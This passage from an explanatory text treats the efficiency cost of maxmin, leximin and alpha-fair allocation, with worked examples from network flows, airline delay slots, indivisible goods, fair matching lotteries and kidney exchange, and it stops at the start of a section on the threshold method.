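A network with five flows and three links of capacity 1 reaches the maxmin bound. Each link carries one short flow, and two long flows cross all three links. Throughput is highest when the long flows get nothing and each short flow gets 1, for a total of 3. Under maxmin fairness, each link divides its capacity equally among three flows, so all five flows get 1/3 and the total is 5/3, a loss of 44.4 per cent.

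The loss grows with the length of the chain. With 50 links, 50 short flows and 49 long ones, every flow gets 1/50 under maxmin fairness. The total is 1.98 instead of 50, a loss of 96 per cent.

Suppose two parties divide 2 units of a resource, and neither can have a share above 1. The first party needs 2 units for each unit of its share, and the second needs 1. The highest possible total is 1.5, with a share of 0.5 for the first party and 1 for the second. Maxmin fairness gives each party 2/3, for a total of 1.33, which is 11.1 per cent less.

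### Why the loss cannot be larger

The maxmin bound has a short proof. Scale the shares so that every party's maximum is 1, and let *t* be the smallest share under maxmin fairness. No feasible list gives everybody more than *t*. Because the feasible set is convex, there are then non-negative prices γ₁, …, γₙ, adding up to 1, such that every feasible list *u* satisfies

γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + … + γₙuₙ ≤ *t*.

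If we multiply each party *j*'s share by γⱼ, the sum of the results is at most *t*. Each party can reach a share of 1 on its own, so no γⱼ can exceed *t*.

Now consider the list with the highest total, *S*. Giving everyone a share of 1 would cost 1, which is 1 − *t* over budget. The planner must cut some shares to save that amount, and each unit cut saves at most *t*. The cuts therefore add up to at least (1 − *t*)/*t*, which gives

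*S* ≤ *n* + 1 − 1/*t*.

The fair total is at least *nt*, because nobody gets less than *t*. The planner therefore keeps at least *nt*/(*n* + 1 − 1/*t*) of the highest total. This fraction is smallest when *t* = 2/(*n* + 1), where it equals 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

The proof also gives a better bound when the planner knows *t*. With five parties, the loss is at most 37.5 per cent if *t* is 1/4 or 1/2, and zero if *t* is 1/5 or 1. At *t* = 1, everyone can have their maximum at once. At *t* = 1/5, the parties compete so directly that the highest total is 1, and an equal split reaches it. The loss is largest between these extremes, when some parties can do well together but others get in the way of many.

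### Choosing the scale

The bound depends on equal maximum shares. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend it to unequal ones. If the largest maximum share is *r* times the smallest, their bound for maxmin fairness becomes

1 − 4*rn*/(*rn* + 1)²,

as if there were *r* times as many parties. For two parties and *r* = 10, the limit rises from 11.1 to 81.9 per cent.

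Suppose two people share a machine for an hour. The first can produce 10 units an hour with it and the second only 1. Maxmin fairness gives the first person 1/11 of the hour and the second 10/11, so that each produces 0.91 units. The total is 1.82 units, 82 per cent less than the 10 the first person would produce with the whole hour.

Planners often avoid this by *normalising* the shares, which means dividing each party's share by its maximum. They also normalise because the original units may not be comparable. For example, there is no obvious reason to treat a minute of delay for one airline as equal to a minute for another. In the machine example, maxmin fairness on the normalised shares gives each person half an hour, and both reach half of what they could have produced alone. Every way of dividing the hour has the same total on this scale, so maxmin fairness gives up no total utility.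 In the original units, the two people produce 5 and 0.5, and their total of 5.5 is still 45 per cent less than the highest total.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the same solution for bargaining between two people. They settle on the efficient outcome that gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain from an agreement. This is weighted maxmin fairness, with each person's maximum gain as the weight.

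Normalising can change who counts as worst off. In the medical example, maxmin fairness in the original units gives the three patients 25, 25 and 5. The third patient, whose welfare takes ten times as many resources to raise and cannot exceed 5, has the least. The total is 45 per cent below the highest possible total of 100.

On the normalised scale, however, the allocation 25, 25 and 5 gives the third patient 100 per cent of the maximum and the others only 25 per cent. The maxmin fair allocation is now 40, 40 and 2, which gives every patient 40 per cent. The utilitarian allocation also changes. It is now 25, 25 and 5, which gave up so much total utility before, because its normalised shares add up to 1.5, the highest possible total. The shares for 40, 40 and 2 add up to only 1.2.

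Normalising by each person's maximum utility therefore involves a moral judgement, even if the planner only wants to make the numbers comparable. If a network user wants only 2 units of data per second, 2 can reasonably be treated as full satisfaction. But a patient who can never be well is badly off partly because their maximum is low, and dividing their utility by that maximum removes the reason for giving them priority.

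### Between total utility and maxmin

A planner who finds maxmin fairness too expensive can choose a rule between it and the utilitarian rule. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, introduced a family of such rules to network engineering. An *α-fair* allocation maximises the sum over all parties of

*x*^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or of log *x* when α = 1, where *x* is the party's share. The GATE system's objective for traffic between data centres is the same apart from a constant. Bertsimas and colleagues trace this function to work on inequality by the economist Anthony Atkinson in 1970.

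Proportional fairness is the case α = 1. An allocation is proportionally fair if, in a move to any other feasible allocation, the parties' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. For other values of α, the same test applies with each party's gain or loss divided by *x*^α instead of *x*.

As α grows, the α-fair allocation approaches the maxmin fair one. Mo and Walrand prove this for networks by contradiction. If the allocations approached some other limit, one flow could gain a small amount while only faster flows lost the same amount each. When α is large enough, the gain would add more utility than all those losses remove. The change would therefore increase the sum of α-fair utilities, so the allocation could not have been α-fair.

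The network with three short and two long flows shows how the shares change. Let *x* be the rate of each long flow, so that each short flow gets 1 − 2*x*. A small increase for one long flow takes the same amount from three short ones, so at the optimum

*x*^(−α) = 3(1 − 2*x*)^(−α), which gives *x* = 1 / (2 + 3^(1/α)).

A short flow therefore gets 3^(1/α) times as much as a long one. The table's last column compares the smallest share with the 1/3 that every flow gets under maxmin fairness.

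| α | Each long flow | Each short flow | Total | Loss of total utility | Loss to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 2.64 | 12% | 73% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.93 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.72 | 43% | 4% |
| ∞ (maxmin fairness) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44% | 0% |

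At α = 1, a long flow has a third of a short flow's rate but uses three links, so every flow uses the same amount of capacity. This is also a natural kind of equality, measured by capacity used instead of data delivered. At α = 2, the rule minimises the sum of 1/*x*, where 1/*x* is the time a flow takes to send one unit of data. Virtamo's *Fairness* calls this minimising potential delay.

Mo and Walrand wanted sources to reach such allocations without help from the network's switches. A source can estimate how many of its packets are queued from its window size, its rate and the delay on an empty network. If every source adjusts its window to keep the same number of packets queued, the rates are proportionally fair. For a higher α, slower sources must keep more packets queued.

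They simulated the proportionally fair version with five connections of different lengths. The fastest connection sent 1.26 times as much as the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under a standard Internet method. They considered their method mainly of theoretical interest for α above 1, partly because the queues it needs vary so much.

Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the *price of efficiency*, which is the fraction by which the smallest share falls below its maxmin level, as in the last column of the table. For four parties with equal maximum shares, α = 2 limits the loss of total utility to about 30 per cent and the loss to the worst-off to about 32 per cent. Maxmin fairness eliminates the loss to the worst-off and raises the limit on the loss of total utility to only 36 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore suggest that a manager dividing resources among four parties should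 choose α between about 0.5 and 2, or else choose one of the extremes.

### Flight delays

Bertsimas and colleagues tested these rules on American air traffic data. When bad weather reduces the capacity of airports and airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration assigns take-off and landing slots in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had shown that optimisation could cut total delay by close to 10 per cent, but the agency had adopted none of their proposals, which did not specify how the airlines would share the savings.

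The test covered four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day between 54 airports. An airline's share was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing practice. The results for 13 May 2005 were:

| | Utilitarian | α = 1 | α = 2 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 0 | 892.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 990 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 990 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
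| Airline 4 | 2,250 | 1,215 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total minutes saved | 4,230 | 3,952.5 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

Maxmin fairness reduced the total saving by 8.5 per cent on the first day, far below the limit of 36 per cent for four parties, and by 5.6 per cent on the second, 27 July 2006. The utilitarian rule gave one airline nothing on the first day and two airlines nothing on the second, which helps explain why airlines might resist it.

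The loss was much larger, at 31 per cent on the first day and 27 per cent on the second, when Bertsimas and colleagues counted the delay of each passenger instead of each flight. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so a minute saved on one of their flights counted for more. To equalise the airlines' savings in passenger-minutes, the planner had to shift some of the time saved from fuller planes to emptier ones. The limit on the loss also rises to about 53 per cent, because the maximum shares are no longer equal.

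For the same weather and flights, the loss was 8.5 or 31 per cent, depending on the unit. In both versions the parties are airlines, so equal savings for airlines do not mean equal savings for their passengers.

### Goods that cannot be divided

If the feasible set is not convex, the loss can approach 100 per cent even with two parties and equal maximum shares. For example, if the only possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), the last is maxmin fair because either party can gain only if the other falls from 0.01 to 0. Its total is 0.02, which is 98 per cent below the highest possible total of 1. If the planner can toss a coin to choose between the first two outcomes, each party expects 0.5 and the loss disappears, though one party still ends up with nothing.

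The loss is less extreme when two people divide a set of indivisible goods. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, assume that a person's value for a set of goods is the sum of their values for each good, and scale these values so that the whole set is worth 1 to everyone. With two people, leximin then loses at most a third of the highest possible total utility.

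An example with three goods comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Both people value the first good at 0.5. One person values the second at 0.49 and the third at 0.01, and the other person's values for these two are reversed. The total is highest, at 1.48, when each person gets the good they value at 0.49 and one of them also gets the first good. Leximin gives one person the first good and the other person the remaining two, so each has 0.5 and the total is 1.

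The possible loss grows towards 100 per cent as the number of people increases. For example, in a chain of five people and five goods adapted from Bei and colleagues, person 1 values only good 1, at 1. Person 2 values good 1 at 0.99 and good 2 at 0.01, person 3 values good 2 at 0.99 and good 3 at 0.01, and so on down to person 5.

The utilitarian rule gives good 1 to person 1 and leaves person 2 with nothing, while the others get the goods they want. The shares are 1, 0, 0.99, 0.99 and 1. Leximin must give person 2 something, and the only option is good 2. This pushes person 3 down to good 3, person 4 to good 4 and person 5 to good 5. Person 2 gains 0.01, but persons 3, 4 and 5 each fall to 0.01. Person 1 still has 1, so the total drops from 3.98 to 1.04, a loss of 74 per cent.

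Proportional fairness would not help here. Its equivalent for indivisible goods maximises the product of the shares, so it picks the leximin allocation, the only one that keeps every share above zero. Bei and colleagues show that the highest total can exceed the total under either rule by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people. For divisible goods, the corresponding factor for proportional fairness grows only with the square root of that number.

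Lotteries reduce the loss in the chain but do not remove it. The planner could decide by lottery whether person 1 or person 2 gets good 1 and leave everyone else's allocation unchanged. Both would expect about 0.4975, and the expected total would be about 3.975. This lottery is not maxmin fair in expected shares, because person 2 can gain slightly from sometimes taking good 2. The fair lottery gives everyone about 0.5, for a total of 2.5. It raises the lowest expected share by 0.0025 and lowers the total by almost 1.5.

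Leximin does guarantee a total of at least 1, the value of the whole set to one person. If the total were lower, each person would value someone else's bundle more than its owner did. Linking each person to the owner of such a bundle would create a cycle. Giving everyone in the cycle the bundle of the person they link to would improve the sorted list of shares, so the original allocation could not have been leximin.

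Maximin alone gives no such guarantee when there are three or more people. Suppose two people want only the first of three goods and the third person wants only the second. At least one person must get nothing they want, so the lowest utility is always zero. Every allocation is therefore a maximin optimum, including one that gives all three people goods they do not want.

### Large markets with random values

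Worst cases depend on particular patterns of values, such as the chain. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) instead draw each person's value for each good independently from the same continuous distribution of non-negative numbers. They prove that the price of fairness tends to zero in two kinds of large market, in the sense that a loss above any fixed percentage becomes ever less likely.

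In the first kind, the number of people is fixed and the number of goods grows. The distribution must have a finite mean and variance. If the planner gives each good to whoever values it most, every person is equally likely to get it. Over many goods, chance differences average out and everyone's total utility is nearly the same, so the utilitarian allocation is already almost maxmin fair.

In the second kind, the numbers of people and goods grow together, with a fixed whole number of goods per person. The simplest case has *N* people and *N* goods. The utilitarian rule again gives each good to whoever values it most, but now it leaves about 37 per cent of people with nothing. Maxmin fairness gives everyone one good. In a large market this gives up little total utility, because a person who misses a favourite good can usually get another they value almost as much.

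To find the smallest share, Glazner and Leshem keep only the pairs of people and goods worth at least some threshold, and check whether everyone can still get a good. In a large random market, everyone can when each pair's chance of reaching the threshold is slightly more than (ln *N*)/*N*. The smallest share is therefore close to the value that a fraction (ln *N*)/*N* of draws exceed. Under the utilitarian rule, the average value of a good is close to the value that a fraction 1/*N* of draws exceed. The loss vanishes if the ratio of these two values approaches 1 as *N* grows.

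How quickly this happens depends on the distribution. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 people, the smallest share is about 0.993, so the loss is at most about 0.6 per cent. If values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the smallest share is about ln *N* − ln ln *N*, or 4.98 for 1,000 people, while the utilitarian average is about 7.49. The loss is therefore at most about a third, and this bound falls below 10 per cent only when there are more than 10¹⁸ people. The actual loss may be much smaller, because most people get more than the smallest share.

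The theorem for this second kind of market requires the distribution of values to have either a finite upper limit or a *Weibull-type tail*. Let *V*(*y*) be the value that a fraction *e*^(−*y*) of draws exceed. The tail is Weibull-type if *V*(*y*) grows roughly like a fixed power of *y*. The exponential distribution has such a tail, since its *V*(*y*) is proportional to *y*, and so does the positive half of the normal distribution.

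Lognormal and Pareto distributions, which economists often use for incomes and firm sizes, do not qualify because their largest values grow too fast. With Pareto values, the smallest share becomes an ever smaller fraction of the utilitarian average as the market grows, so the proof fails. Glazner and Leshem leave open what happens to the loss.

Real markets can also violate the assumption that every pair has the same chance of a high value. A rider can use only nearby drivers, and a patient can accept only compatible organs. If the number of useful partners per person stays fixed as the market grows, some people will have no good alternative, however many drivers or organs there are elsewhere. Agreement about which goods are best also violates independence, but it does not always mean that fairness gives up much total utility. If everybody values each good identically, total utility is the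 same whoever gets each good.

Differences between people are a more serious problem. In the random model everyone has the same prospects, so nobody consistently gains less from the goods than others do. Suppose one person gets 10 from every good and another gets 1. With many goods, maxmin fairness gives the second person ten elevenths of them and loses 82 per cent of the maximum total utility, as it did with the shared machine. Adding more goods does not reduce that percentage.

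## How can a matching be fair when some people must go unmatched?

A *bipartite matching* pairs members of one group, such as applicants, with members of another, such as jobs, so that each member is in at most one pair. A pair is acceptable only if the applicant qualifies for the job. In this section every match counts equally, so an applicant's share is 1 if they get a job and 0 if they don't. A *maximum matching* contains as many pairs as possible.

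When there are more applicants than jobs, every matching leaves somebody with 0. The smallest share is then always 0, so every matching satisfies maximin, even one that fills no jobs. Leximin picks the matchings with the fewest zeros, which are the maximum matchings, but it ranks these equally. An applicant without a job may know that a different maximum matching would have included them. *Fair-by-design matching* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2018) points out that an applicant may be left out only because of the order in which a computer program reads the list of names.

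When some people must go unmatched, a planner can draw the matching from a lottery and apply the maxmin rule to each person's chance of a match. If *n* people qualify for a single job, each gets a chance of 1/*n*. This is fair ex ante, but ex post one person still has the job and the others have nothing.

### Four applicants and three jobs

García-Soriano and Bonchi illustrate the rule with four applicants, here called A, B, C and D. Only A qualifies for job 1. B and D qualify for jobs 2 and 3, and C qualifies only for job 3. The table gives the probability of each matching under three lotteries.

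| Matching | Equal chances | Fair lottery | Another fair lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 1, B in 2, C in 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A in 1, B in 2, D in 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A in 1, D in 2, B in 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A in 1, D in 2, C in 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Job 1 empty, D in 2, C in 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first lottery gives each of the four applicants a 2/3 chance of a job. But a third of the time it leaves job 1 empty while A, the only person who can do it, has no work. Giving A the job in those cases would hurt nobody, so the lottery is not maxmin fair.

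Under the second lottery, A always has a job. B's chance is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3, C's is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and D's is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. Taking A's job away would not help the others, because they cannot use it. B, C and D share two jobs, so their chances add up to at most 2, and one can rise above 2/3 only if another falls below it.

The third lottery gives each person the same chance of being matched as the second. In general, several lotteries may be maxmin fair, but a given person's chance is the same in all of them. This is because the possible lists of chances form a compact convex set, which contains exactly one maxmin fair list.

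Drawing one of the four maximum matchings at random, with equal probability, would not be fair. B and D each appear in three of them, but C appears in only two, so C would have a 1/2 chance of being matched instead of 2/3.

### Why fairness costs no matches

Any matching that is not maximum can be changed into a maximum one without dropping anybody. Suppose B has job 3, C needs job 3, and job 2 is empty. B can move to job 2, and C can take job 3.

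The general argument, which goes back to the mathematician Claude Berge, compares a matching with a larger one. If we draw both in the same diagram, their lines form separate chains and loops that alternate between the two matchings. At least one chain must contain one more line from the larger matching than from the smaller. If we replace the smaller matching's lines on that chain with the larger one's, one more applicant gets a job, and everyone on the chain who already had a job still has one, though perhaps a different one.

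A maxmin fair lottery therefore draws only maximum matchings. If it drew a smaller one, we could extend that matching, raising somebody's chance and lowering nobody's. So the price of fairness is zero. The fair lottery also satisfies leximin ex post, since every maximum matching leaves the same number of people unmatched. Fairness in chances and fairness in outcomes don't conflict here, though they did when the lottery was between (1, 3) and (2, 1).

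Mathematicians describe this structure as a *matroid*. Call a group of people matchable if one matching can include all of them. The matchable groups form a matroid because they have two properties:

- Every part of a matchable group is matchable.
- Within any set of people, all the matchable groups that cannot take in another member of the set have the same size.

García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that in every matroid problem, the maxmin fair lottery also has the smallest gap between the best and worst chances among Pareto efficient lotteries. In the example the gap is 1/3. The comparison has to exclude inefficient lotteries because the lottery with equal chances has no gap.

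Outside matroids, both results can fail. In an example adapted from theirs, a planner can serve P and Q together, P and R together, or S alone. The maxmin fair lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3, so P has a 2/3 chance of being served and the others each have a 1/3 chance. It serves 1.67 people on average, although the planner could always serve two. Choosing S half the time and the other options a quarter of the time each would shrink the largest gap between two people's chances from 1/3 to 1/4. But Q and R would then each have a chance of only 1/4, which is lower than anyone's chance under the maxmin fair lottery.

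### The most crowded group

To find the fair chances, we need to know which people compete for too few jobs. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that everyone can have a job exactly when the members of every group of applicants together qualify for at least as many jobs as there are people in the group. This result is called *Hall's marriage theorem*.

García-Soriano and Bonchi extend the theorem to lotteries. A lottery can give each applicant *i* a chance of at least αᵢ exactly when every group *S* satisfies

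(number of jobs open to *S*) ≥ (sum of αᵢ over the members of *S*).

Setting every αᵢ to 1 gives Hall's theorem. The condition is clearly necessary, because no matching can place more members of a group than there are jobs open to them. It follows that the highest chance a planner can guarantee to everyone is the smallest value, over all groups, of

(number of jobs open to the group) / (number of people in the group).

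In the example, this ratio is 3/4 for all four applicants together and 2/3 for B, C and D, the most crowded group.

Showing that the condition is also sufficient takes more work, but the idea is simple. To give B, C and D a chance of 2/3 each, we make three copies of jobs 2 and 3 and let each applicant claim two copies. C takes two copies of job 3, B takes two of job 2, and D takes the remaining copy of each. A theorem by Dénes Kőnig then allows us to sort the claims into three rounds so that no applicant and no job appears twice in the same round:

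1. B in job 2 and C in job 3
2. B in job 2 and D in job 3
3. D in job 2 and C in job 3

If we add A in job 1 to every round and draw one round at random, we get the third lottery in the table.

### Computing the lottery

The algorithm repeats this reasoning for one group after another:

1. Find the group with the lowest ratio of jobs to people, taking the largest such group if there is a tie. Each member's chance is equal to this ratio.
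2. Reserve the group's jobs for its members, then remove the group and its jobs. Repeat step 1 with the people and jobs that remain.
3. Within each group, work out how often each person should get each job, and turn these frequencies into a list of matchings.
4. Draw one matching for each group and combine them.

This is water-filling applied to people's chances of being matched, and the chances of the most crowded group stop rising first. Step 2 can exclude people from jobs they qualify for. If two applicants qualify only for the same job, a third who also qualifies for it but has better options never gets it, because that would push the other two's chances below 1/2.

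Checking every group in step 1 would take too long, since 100 applicants form about 10³⁰ groups. García-Soriano and Bonchi instead test a trial chance λ using a flow network. Each applicant sends λ units of flow, divided among the jobs they qualify for, and each job accepts at most 1 unit. At λ = 3/4, A can send the full amount, but B, C and D would need to send 2.25 units to two jobs that accept only 2 in total. The blockage separates the applicants whose fair chance is below 3/4 from the rest.

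The next calculation tests a different λ for each part at the same time, and each calculation halves the range in which a person's chance can lie. With *n* applicants, every fair chance is a fraction with a denominator of at most *n*, so unequal chances differ by at least 1/*n*². The number of calculations therefore grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Megiddo's method for leximin flows would also work for this step, but more slowly.

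A planner can publish the matchings, of which at most *n* − 1 are needed, along with their probabilities, and then hold the draw in public. If C asks why their chance is not higher, the planner can answer that B, C and D qualify for only two jobs between them. Anyone can check this without understanding the algorithm, much as a network user can check a data rate with the bottleneck test.

### Tests on large graphs

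García-Soriano and Bonchi ran the algorithm on 13 public graphs, using a dual-core computer with 16 GB of memory. They compared it with two simpler lotteries. *Random priority* goes through people in random order and keeps each person who can be matched together with everyone already kept. *Probabilistic serial* raises everyone's chance at the same speed, but divides each person's demand equally among their available partners, so it may fail to produce a maximum matching. The table gives running times in seconds for four of the graphs. The times for random priority are for a single draw, and those for probabilistic serial cover computing the chances but not the matchings.

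| Graph | People to match | Possible partners | Acceptable pairs | One maximum matching | Fair lottery | Random priority | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and films | 127,823 | 383,640 | 1.5 million | 0.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 832 |
| MovieLens | 69,878 | 10,677 | 10 million | 1.1 | 319 | 72 | 485 |
| Orkut | 2.8 million | 8.7 million | 327 million | 98 | 382 | over an hour | over an hour |
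| Web trackers | 27.7 million | 12.8 million | 141 million | 52 | 2,271 | over an hour | over an hour |

The fair lottery also gave better chances to the people least likely to be matched. On the graph of actors and films, the worst-off 1 per cent had an average chance of 18.9 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent under random priority and 6.4 per cent under probabilistic serial. On MovieLens, the figures were 3.0, 2.0 and 0.4 per cent. The fair lottery and random priority match the same number of people, so the fair lottery improved the chances of the worst-off without reducing the number of people matched.

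Random priority can fail to be maxmin fair. Suppose two applicants qualify only for job 1, a third qualifies for jobs 1 and 2, and a fourth qualifies only for job 2. Maxmin fairness gives each applicant a 1/2 chance of a job. Random priority gives the first two applicants only a 5/12 chance each and the other two 7/12 each, because when those first two are both at the top of the list, only one of them can get job 1.

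These graphs record things like who acted in which film, and nobody was competing for a place, so the tests are better evidence of speed than of the chances real claimants would have. Even a fair chance can be tiny, and the lowest on the graph of web trackers was about 1 in 2.3 million.

### The egalitarian mechanism

Economists had already proposed the same lottery. *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2004) studies two-sided markets in which each person finds each possible partner either acceptable or unacceptable, and likes all acceptable partners equally. Its *egalitarian mechanism* makes people's chances of an acceptable partner as equal as possible without wasting matches. According to García-Soriano and Bonchi, the paper's two methods for computing it take exponential time, which makes them too slow for large markets.

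Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that the resulting chances are *Lorenz dominant*. This means that, for every *k*, the sum of the *k* lowest chances is at least as large as under any other lottery. In the job example, the sums are 2/3, 4/3, 2 and 3. If we instead pick one of the four maximum matchings with equal probability, the sums are 1/2, 5/4, 2 and 3.

Lorenz dominance is much stronger than leximin optimality. It implies that the same chances are optimal under proportional fairness and every other α-fair rule, so a planner can choose the lottery without deciding how much extra weight the worst-off deserve.

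The mechanism also gives people no reason to misreport which partners they would accept. In the job example, if B claims to qualify only for job 3, B and C become the most crowded group, and B's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If B claims to qualify only for job 2, B's chance stays at 2/3. C would gain nothing by falsely claiming to qualify for job 2, because B, C and D would still share two jobs. *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences* proves a stronger property for each side of the market, *group strategy-proofness*, which means that no group of people on the same side can all gain by misreporting together.

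This protection against lying does not depend on the matroid structure. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah applied the leximin lottery to a Californian school district that had to share unused classrooms among charter schools, each of which needed a certain number of rooms in one building. They show that Lorenz dominance can fail in this setting, but prove that no group of schools can lie in a way that benefits every member.

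### Swapping kidney donors

Many kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a *kidney exchange*, two such patients swap donors if each patient is compatible with the other's donor. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver adapted the egalitarian mechanism to these swaps in *Pairwise kidney exchange* (2005), while helping to set up an exchange in New England.

"Pairwise Kidney Exchange" considers only swaps between two patients because all the operations in an exchange must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could withdraw after their own patient had received a kidney. Even a swap between two patients requires four surgical teams. American surgeons regarded all compatible kidneys from living donors as about equally good, so a patient's share is their chance of a transplant.

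Any patient might swap with any other, so this market does not have two sides. Berge's argument still applies, so the fair lottery again does not reduce the number of transplants, but patients can now be left out in a new way. If three patients are all compatible with each other's donors, two of them can swap and the third is left without a partner. The lottery then gives each a 2/3 chance of a transplant, unless somebody outside the group can swap with the third.

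Roth and colleagues work through an example with 16 patients. Patients 1 and 2 are in such demand that they always receive a transplant. The others fall into three sets:

- Patients 3 and 4 can swap only with patient 1, so each has a chance of 1/2.
- Patient 5 and two groups of three compete for patient 2. Each group can arrange one swap internally, which provides four transplants, and patient 2 makes a fifth possible. All seven patients have a chance of 5/7.
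- The last five patients can always arrange two swaps among themselves, so each has a chance of 4/5.

The chances add up to 2 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 12, the most patients that any set of swaps can treat. Patient 5 is also compatible with patient 1, but the fair lottery never pairs them, because patients 3 and 4 have no other option.

Hospitals were more familiar with priority lists, which they used for kidneys from deceased donors. A priority rule goes down the list and includes each patient who can be treated together with everyone already included. Because of the matroid structure, this also treats the maximum number of patients, and including a patient near the top never excludes more than one patient further down. A hospital could therefore put patients who rarely find a compatible donor at the top of the list without reducing the number of transplants. But if patient 3 ranks above patient 4,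 patient 4 has no chance of a transplant, whereas the egalitarian lottery gives both a chance of 1/2.

Under either rule, a patient cannot gain, and may lose, by refusing a compatible kidney or concealing a willing donor. For priority lists the proof is short. If a patient goes untreated after reporting every option, hiding some would not help, because it removes possible sets of swaps and adds none. Roth and colleagues note that families may have other reasons to hold back, such as not wanting a sibling to donate until they have ruled out a parent.

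### Larger exchanges

Exchanges among three patients allow more transplants but break the matroid structure. In another example from Roth and colleagues, patient 1 can either swap with patient 4, which treats two patients, or join a three-way exchange with patients 2 and 3, which treats three.

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, compare the rules on a case with the same structure. Leximin chooses each option half the time, so patient 1 is certain of a transplant and the others each have a chance of 1/2. The expected number of transplants falls from 3 to 2.5, a price of fairness of 17 per cent. Proportional fairness chooses the three-way exchange two thirds of the time and loses 11 per cent. The rules no longer agree, and the planner again has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off. Fairness ex ante also conflicts with fairness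 ex post, since leximin applied to the outcomes would always choose the three-way exchange, and patient 4 would never receive a transplant.

Chang and colleagues prove that if each exchange involves at most three patients, a planner can include any one patient who belongs to some possible exchange and treat at most three fewer patients than the maximum. In a large pool, three transplants are a small fraction of the total.

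They tested their method on 25 pools built from the records of an American exchange programme, each with 200 patients and 10 *non-directed donors*, who offer a kidney without having a patient of their own. Such a donor can start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient. With chains and three-way exchanges allowed, the leximin lottery used only solutions that treated the maximum number of patients, yet gave about a 1 in 5 chance to patients whom a standard program almost always left out. Randomly shuffling the program's input before each run was nearly as fair and much easier to implement.

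When Chang and colleagues allowed only two-way and three-way exchanges, the maximum number of patients who could be treated averaged 47.5 per pool. With two-way exchanges alone, it averaged 35.1. A programme that banned three-way exchanges could be fair without treating fewer patients than the maximum, but that maximum would be about a quarter lower. With three-way exchanges allowed, giving a positive chance to every patient who belonged to some possible exchange meant treating at most one patient fewer than the maximum in about half of the pools.

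### Patients who are hard to match

Doctors call patients *highly sensitised* if they have antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys. According to *Kidney transplant outcomes in HLA desensitized patients*, these patients make up 30 to 40 per cent of waiting lists worldwide. Exchange programmes that maximise the number of transplants tend to pass them over, and *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) reports that they wait three times as long as other patients.

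Much of the later work on kidney exchange therefore gives priority to highly sensitised patients as a group, instead of equalising individual chances. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) describes the usual definition of "highly sensitised" as a score of at least 80 on a 0-to-100 scale of how hard it is to find a compatible donor. In 2014, John Dickerson and colleagues proposed a rule that first guarantees this group a set fraction of the most transplants it could receive, then maximises the total number of transplants. They showed that in a standard model with random compatibilities and no non-directed donors, the price of fairness is at most 2/33, or about 6 per cent.

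McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, prove that non-directed donors do not raise this limit, and that the price of fairness falls to zero when there is more than one such donor for every eight patients. But real pools have fewer compatible pairs than the model, and the worst-case loss is much larger. If patient 4 in the example above is the only highly sensitised patient, the rule always chooses the swap and loses a third of the transplants. If a single transplant for such a patient uses up a donor who could have started a chain of ten transplants, the loss is 90 per cent.

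McElfresh and Dickerson propose a compromise rule that puts highly sensitised patients first as long as the difference in total utility between them and other patients stays within a threshold. Otherwise, the rule maximises overall utility. Policymakers choose the threshold, which also limits the price of fairness.

Group priority raises other questions about who should come first. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* argues that there is an advantage in treating urgent patients before highly sensitised ones. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, object that the usual criteria ignore characteristics such as race and gender. They require that the chance of a match not depend on such characteristics among patients with the same level of sensitisation.

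The leximin lottery needs no such categories, because it gives priority to whoever has the lowest chance of a match, whatever the reason. But it considers only the current pool, so waiting for years gives a patient no priority over one who arrived yesterday. It also does nothing for patients with no possible exchange in the pool. Their chance is zero under every lottery, and Chang and colleagues remove them before the calculation.

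## What changes when matches differ in value or people receive several items?

When every match counts equally, a fair lottery never reduces the number of matches. But if people value the same item differently, raising the smallest share, or *floor*, can lower total utility even when everybody gets something. A computer can quickly find the highest possible floor when each person receives one item, but no known method is fast in every case when people can receive several.

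### The threshold method

Suppose three people, A, B and C, must each take one of three jobs. The table gives the value of each job to each person.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 |

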